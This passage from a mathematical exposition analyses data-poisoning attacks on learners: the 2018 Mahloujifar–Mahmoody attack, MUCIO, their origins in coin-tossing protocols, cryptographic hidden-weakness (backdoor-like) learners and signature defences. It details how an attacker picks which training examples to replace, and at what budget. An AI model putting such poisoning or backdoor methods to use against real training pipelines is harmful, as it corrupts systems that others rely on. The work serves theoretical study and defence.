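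Azuma's inequality covers such sums. Suppose that m random steps all lie between −τ and τ and that each has an average of at least zero given the steps before it. Then for every s > 0

Pr[t₁ + … + t_m ≤ −s] ≤ e^(−s²/(2mτ²)).

To prove it, take any λ > 0. The function e^(−λt) is convex, so between −τ and τ it lies below the line joining its endpoints. Since t_i averages at least zero, the average of e^(−λt_i) is at most the line's value at 0, (e^(λτ) + e^(−λτ))/2, which is at most e^(λ²τ²/2). Multiplying over all m steps bounds the average of e^(−λ(t₁ + … + t_m)) by e^(mλ²τ²/2). Markov's inequality then bounds the probability by e^(−λs + mλ²τ²/2), and setting λ = s/(mτ²) gives the result.

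The final value of f equals μ plus all the gains, so it is at least μ + t₁ + … + t_m. If the attack fails, that value is 0 and the kept steps must add up to −μ or less. Therefore

Pr[the attack fails] ≤ e^(−μ²/(2mτ²)).

The many small steps of the honest data mostly cancel, and with τ well below μ/√m they almost never use up the initial μ. To bring the failure probability down to 1 − ρ, the attacker chooses

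τ = μ / √(2m · ln(1/(1 − ρ))).

### How many examples the attacker changes

A small τ limits the effect of bad luck on the estimate but makes the attacker intervene more often. To count the interventions, we compare the average gain at each position with the probability of an intervention there.

If the best candidate gains at least τ, the attacker intervenes and the estimate rises by at least τ. If not, the attacker intervenes only against honest examples that would have lowered the estimate by τ or more. With no interventions the average gain would be zero. Each intervention replaces a loss of at least τ by a gain of at least zero, so the average gain is at least τ times the probability of intervening. Adding up over all positions gives

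τ · E[number of interventions] ≤ Pr[f = 1 after the attack] − μ ≤ 1 − μ,

and so the average budget is at most (1 − μ)/τ. With the value of τ above, this is

((1 − μ)/μ) · √(2m · ln(1/(1 − ρ))).

For 10,000 examples, an initial failure probability of 0.1 and a target of 0.99, τ is about 0.00033 and the bound is 2,731 changes.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody state only an average budget, but the same bookkeeping also yields a hard limit. At each position, take the gain and subtract τ if the attacker intervened. Call the result d_i. When the best candidate gains at least τ, d_i is not negative. At all other positions it lies between −τ and τ and has an average of at least zero, by the comparison just made. Azuma's inequality therefore applies again, and the sum of the d_i exceeds −μ with probability at least ρ. If T is the number of interventions, the final value of f is

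f = μ + (d₁ + … + d_m) + τT,

which in that case is greater than τT. The final value is then positive, so it must be 1, and T must be below 1/τ. With probability at least ρ, the attack thus succeeds with fewer than 1/τ changes, and an attacker who stops at that number loses nothing from the guarantee. In the example the limit is 3,034 changes. Markov's inequality, applied to the average of 2,731, could not guarantee even a success probability of 0.9 with a limit below the full 10,000.

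The bounds hold for every learner, so they can be far too high for a particular one. The learner discussed earlier counts feature bits among 10,000 examples and errs when at least 5,064 of them are 1. At the start, an example with the bit 1 raises the estimated probability of error by 0.0018, more than five times τ. The attacker therefore makes sure that each of the first 350 or so examples has the bit 1, until the estimate is near 0.987 and another 1 would raise it by less than τ. About half of those examples had the bit 1 already, so the attacker makes roughly 200 changes, including some later corrections. An attacker who waits to see how many ones are missing needs only 66 changes, while the bound for the general attack is 2,731.

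That count assumes a small change to the rule. As written, the rule replaces the honest example whenever some candidate would raise the estimate by at least τ, even if the honest example would raise it as much. This can cause many unnecessary replacements. For the threshold learner with 100 examples and a target of 0.99, the formula gives τ = 0.0044, and from the 25th example onwards every number outside the critical interval raises the estimate by more than that. The attacker would then replace all of the last 76 examples, nearly always exchanging one harmless number for another. The attacker can avoid this by keeping any honest example that would itself raise the estimate by at least τ. The proof still works, since the estimate still rises by at least τ at that position, and the attacker again makes only two changes.

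### Sampling in place of exact estimates

Computing the running estimate exactly would take exponential time because it requires averaging over every possible completion of the training set. The polynomial-time attacker instead simulates the rest of the training many times, using fresh examples from the sampler. The fraction of simulations that end in the bad event approximates the running estimate, and the difference between two such fractions approximates a gain.

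The attacker also can't try every candidate, because there may be far too many possible examples. It draws a limited number from the sampler, labels them with the concept c, and takes the one with the largest measured gain as w. Let γ be the accuracy that the attacker wants. About (1/γ) · ln(2/γ) candidates are enough for two purposes:

- With high probability, at most a fraction γ of honest examples have a gain noticeably above that of w. Candidates better than that may exist, but they are so rare that the honest data will hardly ever contain one either.
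- With high probability, w lowers the estimate by at most 2γ. Gains average zero and can't exceed 1, so a fraction of at least γ/(1 + γ) of all examples have a gain above −γ, and a sample of this size will almost certainly include one.

Each quantity in the proof now has a small error, so a kept step may average −γ instead of zero and may occasionally exceed τ. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove a version of Azuma's inequality that allows for both. Their proof shifts every step up by γ, sets the rare oversized steps to zero, and adds mγ to the failure probability to account for them. The attacker also uses a smaller threshold, μ/(1.9 · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ)))), to allow for the errors. The smaller threshold is the main reason the bound in the example rises from 2,731 to about 4,604 changes.

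The estimates must be very accurate because their errors could all point in the same direction, and the sum of m errors must still be small compared with μ. If any estimate is badly wrong, the proof pessimistically assumes that the attacker changes all m examples, so γ must shrink at least as fast as m^(−3/2) to keep this case from inflating the average budget. For m = 10,000, μ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.99, the paper's formulas give γ = 1.25 · 10⁻⁷. The attacker then tests 130 million candidates at every position, with more than 10¹⁶ rehearsals for each estimate. The whole attack trains the learner about 7 · 10²⁸ times, which would take over two trillion years at a billion training runs per second.

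Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's bound on the running time is

O(m¹² · ℓ / (μ(1 − ρ))⁵).

The bound is polynomial, as the definition of an efficient attacker requires, but doubling the training set multiplies it by 4,096. Part of this growth comes from loose rounding in the proof. Counting the candidates and rehearsals directly gives growth of about m^6.5, ignoring logarithmic factors and training time. A real attacker could also use far fewer rehearsals, since about 20 million per estimate are usually enough to detect a change of 0.0003 in a probability near 0.1. Even that is infeasible if one training run takes an hour. The attack is therefore efficient only in principle. The theorem shows that no learner can force this attacker to take exponential time, but it does not provide a program that anyone could run against a large model.

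### Theorem 3.6: both robustness measures

Theorem 3.6 applies the general result to a deterministic learner that runs in polynomial time. For chosen-instance error, f equals 1 when the learner mislabels the test point x. The μ-to-ρ computational chosen-instance robustness is therefore at most

(2/μ) · √(m · ln(2/(1 − ρ))).

The same attack program must work for every concept that meets the starting condition, and it does because τ depends only on m, μ and ρ. If the learner errs on x with probability greater than μ for some concept, the attacker starts from a higher estimate, so the attack is more likely to succeed and makes fewer changes on average. The attack is also plausible because every example it inserts comes from the sampler with its correct label.

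Replacing μ with 1 − ρ and ρ with 1 − μ gives the bound on the ρ-to-μ computational ε-confidence robustness:

(2/(1 − ρ)) · √(m · ln(2/μ)).

Here the attacker has to rely on the sampling test for the risk, which may give different answers for the same borderline hypothesis. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody refer to the earlier work on p-tampering for this step. One can complete it by letting f be the probability that the test flags the hypothesis. Suppose the test errs with probability at most β when the risk is either at least ε or at most 0.99ε. Then f is at least 1 − β in the first case and at most β in the second. The argument from Azuma's inequality, with β subtracted from the initial estimate, shows that f almost always ends above β, so the risk is then greater than 0.99ε, as the definition requires.

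The two formulas give large bounds in different cases. The chosen-instance bound grows quickly as μ shrinks but slowly as ρ approaches 1. If 1 − ρ is the inverse of a polynomial in m, the logarithm is of order log m, and the bound is a vanishing fraction of m as long as μ is much larger than √(log m / m). The paper's condition, that μ is much larger than log m/√m, is sufficient.

In the confidence bound, the expensive quantity is 1 − ρ, the chance that the learner fails without an attack. The correct condition is that 1 − ρ be much larger than √(log m / m), while μ may be as small as an inverse polynomial. For a bound of order √m up to logarithmic factors, 1 − ρ may shrink no faster than the inverse of a power of log m. The published remark, which fits only chosen-instance error, would allow ρ = 1 − 1/m, and the confidence bound would then exceed m^1.5. (The paper's comment on the range of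 Theorem 3.1 has another slip. It promises a sublinear budget when μ is much smaller than 1/√m, where it should say much larger.)

### The bounds in numbers

This table gives the proved average budget for raising the probability of the bad event to 0.99. It applies to both measures.

| Probability of the bad event without an attack | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 | m = 100,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
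| 0.5 | 921 (9.2%) | 9,207 (0.9%) | 92,072 (0.09%) |
| 0.1 | 4,604 (46%) | 46,036 (4.6%) | 460,361 (0.46%) |
| 0.01 | more than m | 460,361 (46%) | 4,603,614 (4.6%) |

It is unsurprising that an attacker who changes nearly half of a training set can succeed. The share of the data that the bound allows the attacker to change falls as 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples, so the result is interesting only for large training sets. For an initial probability of 0.1, the bound exceeds m, and is therefore uninformative, when m is below about 2,120. With a million examples, it allows the attacker to change 4.6% of them on average.

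At 10,000 examples, the bound is also 43 times the 107 changes that are enough for an attacker with unlimited computation. Nearly all of this gap comes from the factor 1/μ, which arises because the attacker's rule measures gains as differences. When the estimate starts at 0.01, random steps totalling −0.01 would end the attack, so τ must be ten times smaller than when it starts at 0.1. The estimate must then rise almost the whole way from 0 to 1 in steps that may be that small. A later algorithm by Etesami and colleagues avoids this factor by measuring gains as ratios.

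### Where the method comes from: attacks on coin tossing

The attack rule derives from work on a different problem, how far someone can steer a random process by interfering with a few of its steps. Lichtenstein, Linial and Saks (1989), in *Some Extremal Problems Arising from Discrete Control Processes*, studied a process that tosses a fair coin for each of n bits and succeeds if the finished string belongs to a given set. A controller can set some of the bits as the string is being built. If the process succeeds with probability 1/ω without interference, where ω grows with n, the controller can make success almost certain with order √(n · log ω) interventions.

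Their proof uses the combinatorics of sets of bit strings, and the hardest sets to reach are again those defined by a minimum number of ones. So for single bits, a bound that depends only on the logarithm of the initial probability was already known in 1989. The simpler method that Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted does not achieve this bound, but its rule extends beyond bits.

That method comes from cryptography, where parties who do not trust each other want to agree on a random bit. Ben-Or and Linial introduced a version of this problem in 1985 in which everyone hears all messages and an adversary may take over parties during the protocol. If each of n parties broadcasts a random bit and the majority decides, the protocol tolerates on the order of √n corrupted parties. Ben-Or and Linial conjectured that no protocol does better. In *A Lower Bound for Adaptively-Secure Collective Coin-Flipping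 Protocols* (2018), Kalai, Komargodski and Raz proved this up to logarithmic factors for protocols in which each party sends one message of any length.

They first gave a short new proof for the simpler case of one-bit messages. Before each bit, their adversary calculates how far it could move the expected outcome by choosing that bit, and it corrupts the party sending the bit if the shift would exceed 1/(√n · (log n)²). Azuma's inequality shows that the untouched bits have little effect in total. Each corruption moves the expected outcome by at least the threshold, which limits the number of corruptions. They note that Cleve and Impagliazzo had found a related argument in an unpublished 1993 manuscript.

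When each message is a fair bit, the adversary doesn't have to see it before deciding whether to tamper. If a 1 would raise the expected outcome by some amount, a 0 would lower it by the same amount, so when the possible gain is small, so is the possible loss. This symmetry disappears for training examples because they carry much more than one bit.

Haitner and Karidi-Heller (2020), in *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip*, give a simple protocol that shows the difficulty. Each of n parties broadcasts 0 with probability 1/n and 1 otherwise, and the outcome is 1 only if everyone sent 1, which happens about 37% of the time. An adversary who must choose its victims before they speak can corrupt half of the parties and still raise this probability to only about 61%, because any of the others may still send 0. An adversary who hears each message before deciding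 whether to change it can force the outcome to 1 with one change on average.

The threshold learner has the same structure, with an example in the critical interval playing the role of the 0. With 100 examples and an interval of length 0.02, an attacker who replaces 50 examples without looking at them raises the probability of the bad event from 13% to 36%. To reach 99%, the attacker would have to replace nearly all 100 examples.

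Because of such protocols, Kalai and colleagues could not let the adversary choose the outcome when messages are long. They define one adversary who aims for 0 and another who aims for 1, and prove that at least one of them succeeds. This does not help a poisoner, who needs the bad event to occur, because the only adversary that succeeds may be the one that prevents it. Both adversaries also plan backwards from the end of the protocol through every possible sequence of messages, which takes exponential time.

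Mahloujifar and Mahmoody therefore started from the one-bit attack and let the attacker see each honest example before deciding whether to replace it. Goldwasser, Kalai and Park had studied adversaries with this power, called strong adaptive adversaries, in *Adaptively Secure Coin-Flipping, Revisited* (2015). The second condition of the attack rule, which compares the honest example's loss with τ, exists only because of this change. The original count of corruptions must also be adjusted, because every corruption in the one-bit attack raises the expected outcome by at least the threshold, whereas replacing an honest example that would have lowered the expected outcome may only prevent that loss.

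The new attack also improved on earlier results about coin tossing. It works even when messages depend on one another, provided that later honest messages respond to the altered ones. In any protocol where n parties each send one message in turn, a polynomial-time adversary who sees each message before delivery can corrupt on the order of √n parties and force the outcome of its choice with probability 99%. Goldwasser and colleagues had earlier given an attack for adversaries who see messages before delivery, but it took exponential time and covered only protocols in which all parties send their messages at once.

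Haitner and Karidi-Heller later extended the √n limit to protocols in which parties speak many times. In poisoning, the parties correspond to n data providers who each contribute many examples. The result suggests that controlling order √n providers might be enough for an attack, no matter how many examples each one supplies. But their adversary chooses its victims before they speak, so it can't choose which way it pushes the outcome. They announced work in progress on adversaries who see each message first and can push the outcome either way.

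## Rare failures and the best possible budget

The 2018 attack needs a budget of order √m/μ, where μ is the initial failure probability. When μ falls below about 1/√m, the budget exceeds m, the total number of examples, and the bound is vacuous.

The problem lies in the attack rule as well as in the proof. Suppose the threshold learner has 10,000 examples and the bad event is a risk of at least 0.00069, which has probability 0.001 without an attack. The average budget of the 2018 attack is at most 1/τ, so an attacker who wants to make at most 500 changes on average needs τ = 0.002. But the running estimate starts at 0.001. If an example lands in the critical interval, the estimate drops to zero. This drop is smaller than τ, so the attacker keeps the example and can no longer succeed. In half of all runs this happens before the estimate has climbed to 0.002, even though seven changes on average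 would be enough to make the bad event certain.

In 2019 Etesami and colleagues removed this limit with an attack that measures gains and losses as ratios. They named it MUCIO, for "MUltiplicative Conditional Influence Optimizer". Let f again be a function of m independent inputs that equals 1 when the bad event occurs, and let δ be the probability of failure that the attacker will accept. (The paper writes ε for μ, but here ε already stands for a risk.) Their theorem states that MUCIO, working online, makes f equal to 1 with probability at least 1 − δ, changes at most order

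√(m · ln(1/(μδ)))

of the inputs, and runs in time polynomial in m, 1/μ, 1/δ and the length of the examples. Talagrand's inequality gives a budget of the same order for an offline attacker with unlimited computation. Learners that count feature bits need that many changes, so only the constant factor can be improved.

### Ratios in place of differences

MUCIO uses the 2018 attack's running estimate of the bad event's probability. A candidate's ratio is the estimate with that candidate in place divided by the estimate before it. Honest random examples have an average ratio of 1. The attacker picks a small number λ and, at each position, finds the candidate w with the largest ratio.

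- If the ratio of w is at least e^λ, the attacker puts w in the position.
- If it is smaller, but the honest example has a ratio of e^(−λ) or less, the attacker also puts w in the position.
- Otherwise the attacker keeps the honest example.

This attack always succeeds if the estimates are exact. The estimate starts above zero, and an example that would reduce it to zero has a ratio of 0, so the attacker replaces it. At the end the estimate can only be 0 or 1, so it must be 1. Against the threshold learner, the attacker replaces exactly the examples that fall in the critical interval, however small the initial probability is.

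We can count the changes by tracking the logarithm of the estimate, which rises from ln μ to 0, a total of ln(1/μ). Each change of the first kind raises the logarithm by at least λ. At the other positions it falls slightly on average, because ratios that average 1 have logarithms that average less than 0. For example, 1.1 and 0.9 average 1, but their product is 0.99, so their logarithms add up to less than 0.

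Hoeffding's lemma limits this loss. Let x be the ratio of a random honest example and let y be the larger of x and e^(−λ). Then y averages at least 1 and its logarithm lies between −λ and λ, and under these conditions the lemma gives

E[ln y] ≥ −λ²/2.

When the attacker makes a change of the second kind, y equals e^(−λ) but the actual ratio is at least 1, so the logarithm ends up at least λ higher than ln y. Adding up over all positions, with T the number of changes, gives

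λ · E[T] − mλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/μ).

With λ = √(2 · ln(1/μ)/m), the average budget is at most

√(2m · ln(1/μ)).

A logarithm replaces the factor 1/μ in the 2018 bound because, on a logarithmic scale, making μ ten times smaller adds only ln 10 (about 2.3) to the distance the estimate must rise.

### A limit that holds on almost every run

The theorem limits the number of changes on every run, not just the average. Its proof uses the quantity

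e^(λT) / (running estimate),

where T now counts the changes made so far. This quantity starts at 1/μ and ends at e^(λT), since the final estimate is 1. A change of the first kind can't increase it, because the numerator grows by a factor of e^λ and the denominator by at least as much. At any other position it grows by a factor of at most 1/y, and Hoeffding's lemma, applied in both directions, shows that the average of 1/y is at most e^(λ²). After m positions, the average of e^(λT) is therefore at most e^(mλ²)/μ, and by Markov's inequality

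Pr[T ≥ k] ≤ e^(mλ² − λk) / μ.

Choosing λ = k/(2m) makes the right side e^(−k²/(4m))/μ. This equals δ when

k = 2 · √(m · ln(1/(μδ))).

An attacker who stops after k changes therefore fails with probability at most δ. The paper's final calculation uses a different limit, √(2m · ln(8/δ) · ln(2/μ)), which multiplies the two logarithms instead of adding them. For 10,000 examples, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, that limit is 1,008 changes, while the paper's tail bound gives a limit of 679.

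### Old and new budgets

The following table compares the bounds for a million examples and a target probability of 0.99. The two MUCIO columns use different values of λ.

| Initial failure probability | 2018 attack, average budget | MUCIO, average budget | MUCIO, worst-case budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46,036 (4.6%) | 2,146 (0.21%) | 5,257 (0.53%) |
| 0.01 | 460,361 (46%) | 3,035 (0.30%) | 6,070 (0.61%) |
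| 0.001 | more than m | 3,717 (0.37%) | 6,786 (0.68%) |

For 10,000 examples, MUCIO's average budgets are 215, 303 and 372 changes at initial probabilities (μ) of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The old bound is 4,604 at μ = 0.1 and exceeds the number of examples at the other two values. At μ = 0.001, even an attacker with unlimited computing power needs about 155 changes on average against a learner that errs when at least 5,155 of 10,000 feature bits are 1. The new bound of 372 is therefore at most 2.4 times the best possible bound in that case.

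MUCIO's bounds are twice those for an attacker with unlimited computation who sees all the data first. For that attacker, McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of √(m · ln(1/μ)/2) on the average budget, and Talagrand's inequality gives a bound of √(m · ln(1/(μδ))) on the worst-case budget.

These bounds apply to both robustness measures when the learner is deterministic and runs in polynomial time. The μ-to-ρ computational chosen-instance robustness is at most √(2m · ln(1/μ)) for any ρ below 1, plus a fraction of a change to allow for sampling errors. The bound for confidence robustness is the same, with 1 − ρ in place of μ. An average of about 5,257 changes removes nearly all the confidence of a learner with a million examples and a confidence of 1 − 1/m, a case the 2018 attack could not handle.

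In the attack on confidence, MUCIO requires a definite yes or no for each training set, but the attacker can only estimate risk by sampling. The attacker can draw one large test sample at the start and use it for every hypothesis. If a training set takes N bits, there are at most 2^N training sets. A sample size proportional to N/ε, where ε is the risk the attacker wants to force, is enough to make the test reliable for all of them at once, with the usual slack between ε and 0.99ε.

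### When the estimate becomes too small to measure

The polynomial-time attacker estimates ratios from simulations, and this gets harder as the running estimate shrinks. Estimating a probability a within relative error γ takes about 1/(γ²a) simulations. If the running estimate fell to 2^(−m), no feasible number of simulations would produce a single bad event.

MUCIO therefore stops making changes for the rest of the run if the estimate falls to a fixed floor. The proof must show that this is rare. While the attacker keeps honest examples, each step changes the logarithm of the estimate by at most λ in size, and the average change is at least −λ²/2. Azuma's inequality then limits how far the sum of these steps is likely to fall, and the attacker's changes to the examples only raise it.

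With the parameters Etesami and colleagues use for the average budget, the floor is at least μ³δ/(2m), so the number of simulations remains polynomial, though still enormous. For 10,000 examples, μ = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, the floor is about 2 · 10⁻¹⁵ and the proof requires a relative accuracy of about 4 · 10⁻¹². A single estimate near the floor would take about 3 · 10³⁷ training runs. Like the 2018 attack, MUCIO shows what an efficient attacker can do in principle, but nobody could run it with these parameters.

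### Why the attacker must train on distant data

The bad event with a secret bit for each position occurs if at least half of the examples match their bits. Attackers who try only training sets close to the honest one fail against it. Etesami and colleagues prove this for attackers who draw up in advance a list of polynomially many candidates, each differing from the honest training set in at most m^(1−c) positions for some constant c > 0. For every such attacker, some choice of secret bits keeps the attacker's success probability from rising above the initial one half by any constant amount.

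The theorem also holds for other constant values of μ and δ, as long as they add up to less than 1. If they add up to 1 or more, the attacker can reach its target without changing anything.

The proof first reduces the list to a single guess. If a list of polynomial length often contained a bad training set, a random member would be bad with probability at least one over a polynomial. But a single guess almost never works. With a million examples and honest data that are 500 matches short (one standard deviation), an attacker who changes 2,146 examples without knowing the secret bits gains 500 matches with probability below 10⁻²⁵. In general, the chance of gaining about √m matches with about √m blind changes is exponentially small in √m, so the attacker would need exponentially many guesses.

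Reacting to earlier results doesn't help such an attacker either, so an efficient attack must also train the learner on data sets far from the honest training set. This is surprising because the attacker can't use those distant sets as its final answer.

Random simulations can reveal the effect of a single example. To choose the first example, MUCIO fills all other positions at random, so if the bits are fair, each simulated training set differs from the honest one in about half of its positions. With a million examples, matching the secret bit in one position raises the probability of the bad event by about 0.0008. About 14 million simulations, half with each value of the bit, are enough to detect this difference at three standard errors. Simulations near the honest training set would not reveal the effect of any one bit, because those training sets fall so far short of the bad event that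 it fails to occur with either value of the bit.

The distance of the queries matters more here than their order. An attacker could train on one fixed batch of random training sets and use the same results to estimate every secret bit. That attack would also be non-adaptive, but the theorem doesn't cover it because its queries are far away.

### Unequal costs and dependent data

Some examples are harder to change than others. A hospital may check certain records by hand, or an attacker may have to bribe someone to alter them. MUCIO can take this into account. If changing example i costs α_i, the attacker replaces λ with λα_i in the rule for that position, so that it changes an expensive example only for a correspondingly large effect on the ratio. The average total cost is then at most

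√(2 · (α₁² + … + α_m²) · ln(1/μ)).

If a data owner makes 1% of a million examples ten times as hard to change, the sum of squares rises from 1 million to 1.99 million. For μ = 0.1, the bound then rises 41%, from 2,146 to 3,027. Protecting a few examples therefore adds little to the general bound, though it may add much more for a learner that depends on exactly those examples.

The cost of changing an example can also depend on the examples before it. Talagrand proved a stronger result in which the costs can depend on the whole honest training set. Etesami and colleagues left open whether an efficient attack can match it.

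Like the 2018 attack, MUCIO works when the training examples are not independent. A shop's recommendations, for instance, affect what customers buy, and those purchases become the next training examples. If an attacker alters one purchase, later customers see different recommendations, so the later honest data change too. The theorem covers such processes if the attacker can sample the next example given any earlier sequence, including one it has altered. The proof needs no new idea, because the running estimate already depends on the altered examples.

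With independent data, the number of changes is the Hamming distance between the submitted training set and the one that would have existed without an attack. When later examples depend on earlier ones, a single change may alter every example after it, but only the attacker's own replacements count toward the budget. The final training set may therefore have little in common with the unattacked one.

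In the coin-tossing protocols that the 2018 attack covered, MUCIO can also force initially rare outcomes. By corrupting order √n of the n parties, up to logarithmic factors, it raises an outcome's probability from 1/poly(n) to 1 − 1/poly(n). Less is known when parties speak many times. Haitner and Karidi-Heller could reduce their attack's failure probability only to about 1/log log n, which shrinks extremely slowly as n grows.

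### Attackers with only a few changes

MUCIO's worst-case bound gives no useful guarantee to an attacker with a small budget. With 10,000 examples and μ = 0.1, it promises a success probability above the initial 10% only from about 310 changes. Etesami, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin tossing for any number of corruptions*, closed this gap. For any budget of k changes, their attack raises the probability of the bad event by at least

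(1 − (1 − μ/√m)^k) · (1 − e^(−2) − μ),

and a polynomial-time version comes very close to this. For small k the gain is of order μk/√m. In the example, one change raises the probability from 10% to 10.08%, and 100 changes raise it to 17%. With 400 changes the guarantee is 35%, by which point MUCIO's is 82%.

This attack goes back to differences, because every change then adds at least τ to the probability of the bad event. Let s_k be the success probability with at most k changes. The attacks with limits k − 1 and k are identical until the k-th change, so

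s_k ≥ s_(k−1) + τ · Pr[the attacker makes a k-th change].

With no limit on the number of changes, the attack with τ = μ/√m succeeds with probability at least 1 − e^(−2), or about 86%. Its successful runs with fewer than k changes are included in s_(k−1), so the attack makes a k-th change with probability at least 1 − e^(−2) − s_(k−1). Applying this step k times gives the formula. The argument does not work for MUCIO, because a change there may multiply a tiny estimate by e^λ and add almost nothing to the probability.

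The 2021 paper gives an exact answer for examples that are fair bits. Suppose a bad event is at least as likely as the event that the bits contain t or more ones. An online attacker with k changes can raise its probability to at least that of fair bits containing t − k or more ones, and a polynomial-time attacker can come arbitrarily close unless the event is too rare. With 10,000 bits and an initial probability of about 10%, 100 changes raise the probability to at least 77%, compared with the 17% guaranteed for general examples. By Harper's theorem, even an offline attacker with unlimited computation can't guarantee more for every event of that initial probability. For initial probabilities that don't match a count of ones exactly, the online attacker needs at most one extra change. This comparison concerns the hardest bad event of a given probability. Against a particular learner, an online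 attacker may still need many more changes than an offline one.

The 2021 attack also has a simpler rule, which compares the honest example directly with the best candidate and replaces it if the gap is larger than τ. Etesami and colleagues use this rule only with differences, but it improves MUCIO too. Suppose the attacker replaces an honest example whenever the best candidate's ratio is more than e^λ times as large. If one subtracts λ from the logarithm of the ratio for each change, the result lies in an interval of length λ instead of 2λ. Hoeffding's lemma then limits the average loss per position to λ²/8 instead of λ²/2, and the same calculations as before give an average budget of

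√(m · ln(1/μ)/2)

and a worst-case budget of √(m · ln(1/(μδ))). These are exactly the bounds for an unlimited offline attacker. An efficient online attacker can come arbitrarily close to them by making its estimates more accurate.

### Failures too rare to find

The remaining limit is running time, which is polynomial in 1/μ. The attack is therefore efficient when μ is the inverse of a polynomial in m, but not when failures are exponentially rare. With a million examples and μ = e^(−1000), the formula for MUCIO's average budget gives about 44,700 changes, or 4.5% of the data. Damaging training sets therefore still exist fairly close to the honest one, but the attacker would have to simulate about 10⁴³⁴ training sets to see the first failure.

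No other attack that can only query the learner avoids this limitation in general. If the bad training sets are scattered at random with total probability μ, each new query finds one with probability about μ, and failed queries don't help locate them. The theorem therefore rules out computational protection only for failures that an attacker could find by random sampling, so it doesn't apply to a learner whose failures are exponentially rare.

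## What computational hardness can and cannot protect

An efficient attacker can make a bad event almost certain with order √m changes, provided the event is common enough to find by sampling. This is a worst-case limit, and we can use cryptography to build particular learners against which an attacker with unlimited computation may need far fewer changes than an efficient one.

### A learner with a hidden weakness

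A one-way function F is easy to compute but hard to invert. Given F(s) for a random string s, any polynomial-time algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding a preimage, meaning any string that F maps to F(s). A negligible probability shrinks faster than the inverse of every polynomial as the strings get longer. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

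Consider a made-up variant of the learner that counts feature bits among 10,000 examples. Each example now also contains a random string of 256 bits. The learner's program contains a target y, which its designer computed as F(s*) from a random secret string s*. The learner mislabels a certain test point x in two cases:

- At least 5,064 of the feature bits are 1, which happens in about 10% of honest training sets.
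- Some example contains a preimage of y, which practically never happens in honest data.

An attacker with unlimited computation can search the 2^256 strings until it finds a preimage, then put it into one correctly labelled example. This one change is always enough. In a tenth of runs the count is already high enough without it, so the attacker makes 0.9 changes on average.

An efficient attacker can't find a preimage. Querying the learner doesn't help, because a query only tests a guess that the attacker could test by computing F. The attacker therefore has to raise the count, which takes 66 changes on average, as before. With a million examples, the average grows to about 664, while the unlimited attacker still needs 0.9.

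The function that defines the bad event must come from a large family, with one member for each target. If there were only one target, some attack program would have that target's preimage written into its code. The existence of that program would violate the definition of robustness, even if nobody knew which program it was.

The 2018 definition can accommodate such a family because it requires one attack to work for every concept in the class. Each concept can have its own target, and each label can contain both the ordinary label and that target. The learner then reads the target from its training labels, which the attacker can't falsify. An efficient attack that succeeded with one change would then have to find a preimage for every target, and no program of feasible length can store them all.

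### How large the gap can be

For a given initial failure probability μ, the gap between efficient and unlimited attackers can't be much larger than in this example. Even an unlimited attacker must change something whenever the bad event doesn't occur by itself, so it needs at least 1 − μ changes on average to make the event certain. An efficient attacker needs at most about √(m · ln(1/μ)/2). For m = 10,000 examples and μ = 0.1, these limits are 0.9 and 107, so hardness can multiply the average number of changes an attacker needs by at most about 119. In the example, the factor is 73.

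This factor grows with √m, but the efficient attacker has to change a smaller share of the data as m grows, at most about 0.1% at a million examples.

The cap does not apply if the initial failure probability is negligible. Suppose the learner ignores the feature bits and mislabels x only when some example contains a preimage. An unlimited attacker can still cause this error by changing one example, but an efficient attacker will almost certainly fail even if it replaces all 10,000. Hardness therefore protects the learner here, but only from an error that would almost never occur by chance.

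Computational hardness also doesn't protect the learner from its designer. Whoever computed the target y = F(s*) knows a preimage, s*, and can use it to cause the error with one example. An auditor who reads the program sees only F and y.

### Signing the training examples

Digital signatures seem a more practical way to use hardness. A signature scheme has a private key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. Without the private key, no efficient algorithm can produce a valid signature on a new message, except with negligible probability. A trusted source could sign every training example together with its label, and the learner could reject any example without a valid signature.

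The 2018 attack still works on signed data if the attacker can obtain fresh signed examples from the same source, because it picks its replacements from honest samples, which have genuine signatures. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody don't discuss signed data, but their theorem covers it. The signature is part of the instance, and the theorem holds for every distribution of instances and every deterministic polynomial-time learner, including one that checks signatures.

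Against the learner that counts feature bits, the attacker needs fresh signed examples whose bit is 1. About half of all honest examples qualify, so it must collect about 132 for its 66 replacements. Signatures do remove the hidden weakness, even if an insider has leaked s*, because an honest source practically never signs an example that contains a preimage. In general, signatures on single examples keep out invented data but don't stop an attacker from selecting among genuine data.

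An attacker that cannot get fresh signed examples can still copy those it has. It can overwrite an example whose bit is 0 with a copy of one whose bit is 1, and the copy's signature is still valid. A serial number inside the signed text would let the learner reject duplicates.

If each signature also covers the example's position in the sequence, an attacker cannot copy or reorder examples within one training set. But if the source signs many training sets, the attacker can still replace example 17 in one with example 17 from another. The general theorem behind the 2018 attack allows a different distribution at each position, so it applies here too.

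The substitution fails if each signature also identifies the data set. The learner must then require all m examples, because deleting those just above 1/2 is enough to harm the threshold learner. A single signature on the complete data set has the same effect. An efficient attacker can still block training by invalidating the signature, but can't influence what the learner learns. An attacker with unlimited computation could forge a new signature.

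This doesn't contradict the theorem for independent examples, which no longer applies because a signature on the whole set makes the examples dependent. Etesami and colleagues' extension to dependent data assumes a sampler that can continue from an altered sequence, which here would require someone to sign altered data.

A signature protects data only against changes made after the source signs it. If an attacker contributes records to the source, or edits them before it signs, the poisoned data will carry a valid signature. Signing the whole set therefore secures storage and delivery, but many poisoning attacks happen earlier, when organisations collect data from strangers.

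### Where hardness helps: attacks at test time

In data poisoning, replacing a signed training example counts as one change, however long the example is. In an evasion attack on a single test instance, each altered bit counts as a change, so replacing the whole instance and its signature takes many changes. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, showed that signatures can therefore protect a classifier from efficient evasion attacks.

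Their construction starts with any classifier h that has a small risk α but that an attacker can often fool by changing b bits of the instance x. It extends each instance as follows:

1. Generate a fresh pair of keys and sign x with the private key.
2. Encode the public key with an error-correcting code. This produces a string of n bits from which one can recover the key even if a constant fraction of the bits are wrong.
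3. Attach the signature and the encoded key to x, and keep the original label.

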